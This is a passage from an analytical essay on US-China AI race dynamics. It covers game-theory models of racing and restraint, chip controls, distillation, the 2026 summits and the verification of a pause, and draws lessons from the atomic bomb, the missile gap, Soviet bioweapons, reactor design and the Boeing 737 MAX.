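Some people who make this argument surely believe it, but it can support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Tighter limits would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips. Either company could be right, but competition with China doesn't establish which one is.

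China has responded by seeking independence from American technology. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that the country should be self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions would only push Chinese firms to build their own AI industry. American officials can then cite that industry as a reason for more restrictions.

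### Is China in the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of America and China racing for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

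Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They add that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and show no sign of funding a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to them, the leaders want AI to raise productivity as the country moves away from cheap exports. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does, but it commits the country only to "explore" paths for developing it.

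A government could pursue AGI without announcing it, so leaving AGI out of a document is only weak evidence that it isn't doing so. Stronger evidence is that Beijing hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a large state programme would need to do and would struggle to hide. The gap in spending is further evidence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for a single year. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total. But Chinese companies have trouble buying advanced chips, so their low spending may be due more to limited supply than to a lack of interest.

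China does, however, have real ambitions and abilities in AI. Its government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. China also signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times. OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a Chinese company can make American companies move faster whether or not the Chinese government is pursuing AGI.

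The public evidence therefore points more to a competition over cost, adoption and foreign customers than to a state-led race to AGI. The sources are less independent of each other than they look, because Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also conclude that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

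Talk of a race could still help start one. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric was a danger separate from the race itself. If each government hears the other promise dominance, caution starts to look naive and critics may fall silent, as they did over missile accuracy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a Shanghai conference when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

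That is one person's remark, and nobody can know what would have happened if the language had been milder. The mention of AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan might be an early sign that the story is coming true, or it might equally reflect how much the models had improved.

### What kind of game is it?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the rivalry with four numbers in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of catastrophe.

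Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The increase is worth 20 points, a quarter of the 80-point difference between first and second. The table shows what one country can expect for two values of the shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
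| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does (70 against 60, or 50 against 30), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. This makes it an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it can be sure that the other will. The difference comes from the second row. If only the 70 in the first column changed to 50, that game would also become an assurance game.

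Racing together remains stable at the higher cost. Once its rival accelerates, a country bears the shared cost whether or not it accelerates too, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so it still gains 20 by accelerating, however large the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be different if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, racing together stops being stable if the second country's acceleration adds more than 20 to the cost.

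A larger catastrophe reduces how much trust the countries need. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than 20 divided by the shared loss. If the loss is 10, even certainty is not enough. If it is 30, the country needs to be more than 67% sure, and if it is 100, more than 20%.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game that repeats until AGI arrives, with both countries earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. The following results use the first column again and assume that each country sticks to one pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if holding back earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to establish while AGI still looks distant, though in practice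 the faster country would probably earn more in the meantime than the one holding back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. A government would race because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful could also provoke a war with a rival who feared defeat, escape its makers' control, or undermine democracy in the country that won. In RAND's terms, whatever makes A large makes c large too. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a similar point in *Time* in 2023, comparing the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get across by walking carefully, but anyone who runs may drown them all.

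This argument works only on governments that believe in the danger as well as the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is only about the prize. One government that believes only in the prize is enough to cause a race, because in RAND's model, if one country accelerates regardless, the other's best response is to accelerate too.

Leading in AI development may also give a state less advantage than its government assumes. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, not those that led in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools through its factories and training many ordinary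 engineers to use them.

If Ding is right, the country that comes second can still gain a lot. If B rises from 20 to 80, accelerating alone is worth only 5, which is less than the smaller shared cost, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game even though the danger hasn't changed. However, AI may differ from machine tools if it speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. Governments can also race over adoption. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. That definition gives a government reason to deploy AI quickly, whoever invents it.

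The military advantage from AGI is just as uncertain. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because nobody could rehearse such an attack and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders who fear a rival is about to make their nuclear weapons useless may strike first, even if the fear is unfounded.

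Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer if it is open, because the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy, thinks speed itself causes the danger by encouraging everyone to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but countries in a race have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

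### Chips and copying

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Biden administration wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first. Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, because he thought a complete ban would encourage China to develop its own. The policy has remained unsettled, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the limits again just before the November summit.

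Chinese developers can also catch up through distillation, in which they train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

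In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the ideas it picks up from the leader. Each month diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap in capability, so it helps less as the gap shrinks. A leader that stopped completely would therefore stay ahead for 12 months, twice its apparent lead.

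Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. On these numbers, protecting research from copying delays the follower more than restricting hardware does. But this result depends on Gan's estimate that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred it from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, which were both judgements by the AI Futures Project. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share would be 58% with an eight-month lead and 94% with a four-month lead.

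Copying also weakens the case for racing. Lawfare notes that rivals rapidly copy AI advances, so a country that speeds ahead often helps its competitors advance too. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses gives the follower nothing new to copy.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University (2026) credits that meeting with bringing AI into a more practical dialogue between the two countries. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel beforehand, had written that spring that the real threat to AI safety was another nation setting the global standard.

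*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

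Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". But Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that promise.

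None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the countries are in an assurance game, regular contact might also build some of the trust they need to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, contact would do little, because each country would want to accelerate even if it fully trusted the other.

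Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. On November 30, the prime minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue it. Trump's opposition to global rules makes American support doubtful, and a compact without the United States would leave out the companies that lead the field.

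### Why a pause gets harder to verify

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect violations. This is harder than counting missiles because a hospital and an army may use the same AI model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, conclude that checking military AI would require intrusive access to a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and require military systems to carry distinct hardware or verifiable marks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. This arrangement could help control weapons, but it wouldn't reveal whether a civilian laboratory was secretly building a more capable model.

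Gan studies that harder problem, in which the leader and the follower both pause capability research but continue safety work, and each is tempted to restart in secret. Gan assigns a country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and both resume racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

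The inspectors have to reach that 32% before the cheat catches up with the leader. This gets harder every month because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Since the returns to research diminish, this doubles their research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause begins from the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but it advances much faster.

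The inspectors must therefore work faster too, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is how much more it gets from cooperating (2.5) than from racing (1.0).

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

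The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 shortly before the end of month 19, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. This suggests that a treaty would last longer if it limited new chips as well as how countries use them.

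Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement with it could begin at the original cost of monitoring. Chip controls can give inspectors more time by slowing the follower down, a benefit their supporters seldom mention. But they also give the follower a reason to distrust the agreement.

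These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, including a fixed 12 months to catch a cheating leader. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is itself a decisive win. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day would pass the leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still reach the most advanced AI first. If reaching the most advanced AI first is all that matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

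Gan's values describe a prisoner's dilemma, because successful cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement. In an assurance game, successful cheating would be worth less than keeping the agreement, so inspectors would only have to reassure each country that the other was complying.

However, greater danger doesn't always make Gan's agreement easier to sustain. The agreement relies on each country's threat to resume racing if it catches its rival cheating. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race it, so the threat isn't credible at first. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. By month 10.4, monitoring again costs more than the countries are willing to pay.

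## Weapons and reactors developed under state rivalry

Nobody outside a few governments can yet check how well American and Chinese leaders understand each other's AI plans. But the records of some older rivalries are now open, so historians can compare what people believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. They can also see what governments rushed or gave up because of those beliefs, and which of their choices lasted.

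### The German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how fear of a German bomb drove the British and American programmes. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in exile in Britain, warned the government that no shelter could protect people from an atomic bomb. They wrote that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon, so work should start at once.

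The danger was real at first, because Germany had started early and had enough industry to build a bomb. It spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But many of its best nuclear physicists had emigrated, and those who stayed wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work in a reactor. Germany dropped its bomb programme in 1942. That September the United States put General Leslie Groves in charge of its own programme, the Manhattan Project, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

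The Allies repeatedly sabotaged a Norwegian plant that supplied the German atomic bomb project, but Ord finds that they did surprisingly little to learn how far the project had got. The main American effort to find out came after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Late that year Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, learned that the Germans had given up long before. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, that he then decided his presence was "no longer justified" and went back to England. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

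Those who stayed may not all have known the truth. In an interview held by Digital Commonwealth, Rotblat recounts that American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by then other reasons were enough to keep it going. Those who did know the truth could still point to the war with Japan. The project also had about 125,000 workers and a large bill to justify. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, remembered James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

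The United States sped up its work mainly by spending money to develop a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb in parallel. It was less thorough about getting outside review. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb might be hot enough to set off a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this couldn't happen, but because of wartime secrecy no outsider reviewed their work. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in such a calculation should have been below 1%, and isn't sure it was. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they predicted.

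The physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. Telling the Soviets would have given away little, because their spies already had many of the secrets, which probably saved the country one to two years in building its own bomb. Politicians later considered international control of atomic energy, most famously in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the effort failed. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

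The effect of better intelligence on the race would have depended on what each side learned, as in the formal models. Ord suggests that some American scientists might have stopped if they had heard in 1942 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. But news from before 1942, when the German project was still active, would probably have made the Americans hurry. And if the Germans had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their project instead of abandoning it.

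*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* gives a reason to doubt that holding back would have helped. It argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time, and that a pause in AI could have a similar effect. The Soviet test of 1949 and the British test of 1952 support this less than they seem to, because the Soviets had American designs and expanded their programme after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Without the American project, both countries might have taken much longer.

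Developers of frontier AI also assess the dangers of their own unreleased models while rushing to finish them, although some now invite outside testers. Even at Los Alamos, spies leaked key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Ord concludes that a developer that plans to build powerful AI first, and to make it safe just before the end, may have lost its lead by then.

The biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is ownership. One government owned the Manhattan Project and could have ordered it closed. AI belongs to competing companies in more than one country, and customers already depend on it. A bomb project also has a clear end, whereas AI developers release one model after another and earn money from each.

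### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history released by the CIA, Bird and Bird trace this mistaken belief to Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence, biased analysis, and the success of the tests.

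*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists what different parts of the American government predicted in 1960. By September 1961 they had much better evidence, and most agreed on a new estimate, which is in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares the numbers of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers.

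| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Even the lowest figure from 1960 was at least double the correct one. According to the new estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model. But American analysts had been roughly right about the 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe.

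The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile force, always gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. We would expect this if each service's interest in its budget affected how it read thin evidence, though it doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintained that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare but not caused it, and blamed the impression made by the Soviet tests. The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik would have alarmed the public whatever the analysts wrote.

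Under this pressure the United States began or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at once. By the time it learned the true size of the Soviet force, the United States was ahead. The Soviet force then grew, and a later estimate published by the US State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Analysts in 1961 believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along, so this growth may not have been a response to the American build-up. If they were right, the United States had misjudged when the Soviet force would grow more than how large Soviet leaders wanted it to be.

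Better information helped settle the dispute over Soviet missile numbers in late 1961. It came from satellites and spy planes that photographed launch sites and, according to CIA (1975), from agents and intercepted messages. The government could then plan its weapons purchases using more reliable estimates. AI capabilities are harder to measure, because a photograph of a data centre gives a fair idea of its size but not of how capable the models inside are. Anyone can test a rival's public models, though, a check that nobody had on Soviet missiles, so the uncertainty is greatest for models that companies haven't released. People with something to sell can offer guesses about those models, as the Air Force did about Soviet missiles.

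### A ban without inspections

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. This was a rare case of a great power giving up a whole class of weapon without waiting for others to do the same. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons everywhere but included no inspections.

At about the time of Nixon's decision, the Soviet government chose instead to set up a large programme based on the new techniques of genetic engineering (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. These worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the ministries of health and agriculture. Other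 countries learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Soviet officials seem to have acted partly on a false belief about their rival. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for a history of the programme. They found that officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they thought the United States was making it too, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The American government may have encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s it ran a secret campaign to make the Soviet Union believe that the United States had a hidden biological programme. The two historians call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in a summary of their book, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

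We can't tell how much the false belief mattered, because Soviet military leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway and found the belief a convenient argument. The consequences have lasted, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still finds considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has dismantled what it inherited.

Under Nixon, the United States gave up the weapons and suffered no known harm from lacking them, probably because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Restraint is much easier for a government that thinks it can do without the technology, and few governments think that about AI. The Soviet Union did not follow the American example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back because it can see what its rival is doing, but Soviet officials couldn't see that the American programme had ended, and the United States had given them reason to doubt it.

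Of the military cases, biological weapons are probably the most like AI in how hard cheating would be to detect. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. It would be hard to hide the building but easy to hide what it was used for. Inspectors of AI would have one advantage, because employees of a private company can resign and talk to a newspaper, whereas a Soviet scientist had to defect.

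### From submarines to power stations

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going and carries away the heat. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines, although experts considered it inferior to other types.

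*From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (Di Nucci, 2019) reports that researchers were still considering roughly 100 kinds of reactor in 1955. The Navy's nuclear programme, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, tried two of them at sea. The submarine Nautilus had a light-water reactor, and the Seawolf had one cooled by liquid sodium, which gave so much trouble that the Navy chose light water as its standard. That was a sound reason to choose light water for a submarine, but a power station doesn't need a small reactor and can use a heavier, more complicated one.

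American officials wanted to show that they led in peaceful nuclear power as well as in weapons. They had real rivals, since the Soviet Union and Britain both had reactors supplying electricity before the United States opened its first full-scale nuclear power station. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how Rickover's team adapted a naval design for that station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and had the station running in less than four years. The government subsidised larger light-water reactors and, by the end of 1961, had signed 37 agreements to help other countries with nuclear power. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had gained experience in the Navy's programme, licensed their designs in Europe and Japan. At first, Britain, with its gas-cooled reactors, was the only competitor of comparable size and government support.

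A head start can decide such a contest even if the other design is better. Suppose the first type A reactor costs 100, the first type B would cost 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts a type's cost by 10%. After a navy has bought 16 of type A, the next one costs about 65. Type B would be cheaper than that if builders had made as many of them, and even its eighth reactor would cost nearly as little. But somebody would first have to buy seven type B reactors at higher prices.

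Licensing rules then helped keep the choice of light-water reactors in place. In *Pressuring light water*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg points out that these rules developed around light water, so newer types of reactor must meet requirements written for a different design. Lindberg also faults light-water reactors for using fuel inefficiently and leaving more waste than necessary.

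It is much less certain that the designs that lost were better. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021) announces an analysis that found sodium-cooled, gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors no better overall than today's reactors, and significantly worse in some respects. Unbuilt designs also tend to look better than built ones.

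Britain provides a closer test because it kept to gas cooling. In 1965 it ordered the first of its advanced gas-cooled reactors, Dungeness B, which didn't start up until 1982. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* recounts that the economist David Henderson, in an influential 1977 article, counted the whole programme as one of two great British errors, alongside the supersonic airliner Concorde. The reactors did eventually work, and the World Nuclear Association's *United Kingdom* lists eight of them among the country's nine. Britain's troubles can't settle which design was better, because it built only a few reactors and never gained the experience with gas cooling that other countries had with light water. There is good evidence that the Navy's early choice shaped the market, but only weak evidence that it picked the wrong reactor.

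Commercial AI has more in common with power reactors than with bombs. Private companies sell AI and reactors openly, and governments help them because they want their own country's technology to spread. The specialised chips and software behind today's AI have a head start over alternatives, as light-water reactors did, and safety rules written around today's language models could make it harder for a safer design to enter the market. But a reactor runs for decades, while a model is used for perhaps a year, so AI companies have more chances to change course, at least until they have committed to the next generation of data centres.

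### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

The German bomb and the missile gap are weak evidence that governments usually exaggerate their rivals, since these cases are famous partly because the fear was wrong. Soviet leaders expanded their atomic programme in 1942 because they believed, correctly, that the Americans and British were working on a bomb. An American who suspected the Soviet Union of violating the biological weapons ban in 1975 would also have been right. A fairer test would collect every occasion on which a government suspected a rival of a secret programme, including little-known cases, and count how often the suspicion was correct.

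Arms races that end before anyone builds the weapon are also easy to overlook. Ord describes a little-known example from 1943, when some of the leading American atomic scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material. They began to design such a weapon themselves and worked out which substances would do the most harm. They stopped after looking more closely at whether Germany was likely to try it and deciding that it wasn't.

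Historians also know far more about American mistakes than about Soviet ones, because the United States has released many of its intelligence estimates while Russia still officially denies the Soviet biological programme. Ord warns against basing expectations too closely on the atomic bomb and recommends also studying less dramatic technologies, such as semiconductors, which many competing organisations gradually improved.

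## Aircraft and science under commercial and academic rivalry

Commercial aviation gives a fuller picture of how rivalry can affect safety than weapons races do. Investigators usually publish a detailed account of a plane crash within a year or two, while governments often keep the records of a weapons race secret for decades. In science, researchers race each other so often that economists can compare thousands of results.

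### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fullest account of how Boeing came to build the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records in an 18-month investigation.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new small plane for the end of the decade instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By the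 end of August 2011, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

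Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have cut that amount by about 7% to 8%.

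This goal affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. In 2013, employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't know about the added power. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request.

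On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had also started pushing the nose down on the plane's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to turn off. The captain of that flight didn't record this in the maintenance log. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

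### What competition explains

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing updated an old design and why it rushed. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the plane's electronics. Competition also helps explain the promise to Southwest, since an airline that had to retrain its pilots anyway would have had less reason to stay with Boeing.

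The decision to let one sensor control MCAS is much harder to blame on competition with Airbus. The second sensor was already on the plane, and after the crashes Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about this test, and the committee's staff found no evidence that it told the agency.

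When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it didn't repeat its analysis of what could go wrong. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the investigators he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor. Pressure from a rival might lead a company to make these mistakes, but so might bad management alone.

Two comparisons point to Boeing's management as a cause of the MAX crashes. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old design, yet the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Airbus had an easier job, though, because the A320 sits higher off the ground and Boeing had fallen behind. Boeing also had similar problems with its 787, which it designed before the A320neo existed. After two battery incidents in 2013, American accident investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. The committee's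 staff later found much the same with the MAX.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in the MAX programme in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The committee's staff called this regulatory capture, meaning a regulator serving the company it was supposed to restrain. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it, but still let the MAX keep flying.

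Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If it did, the rules were too weak, as the committee's staff concluded.

The crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, more than twice the $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new plane. So Boeing had a large financial reason to make the MAX safe, but it seems to have badly underestimated the danger. Making a company pay for the harm it causes can't do much to reduce a risk its managers haven't recognised.

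### Why airlines share their mistakes

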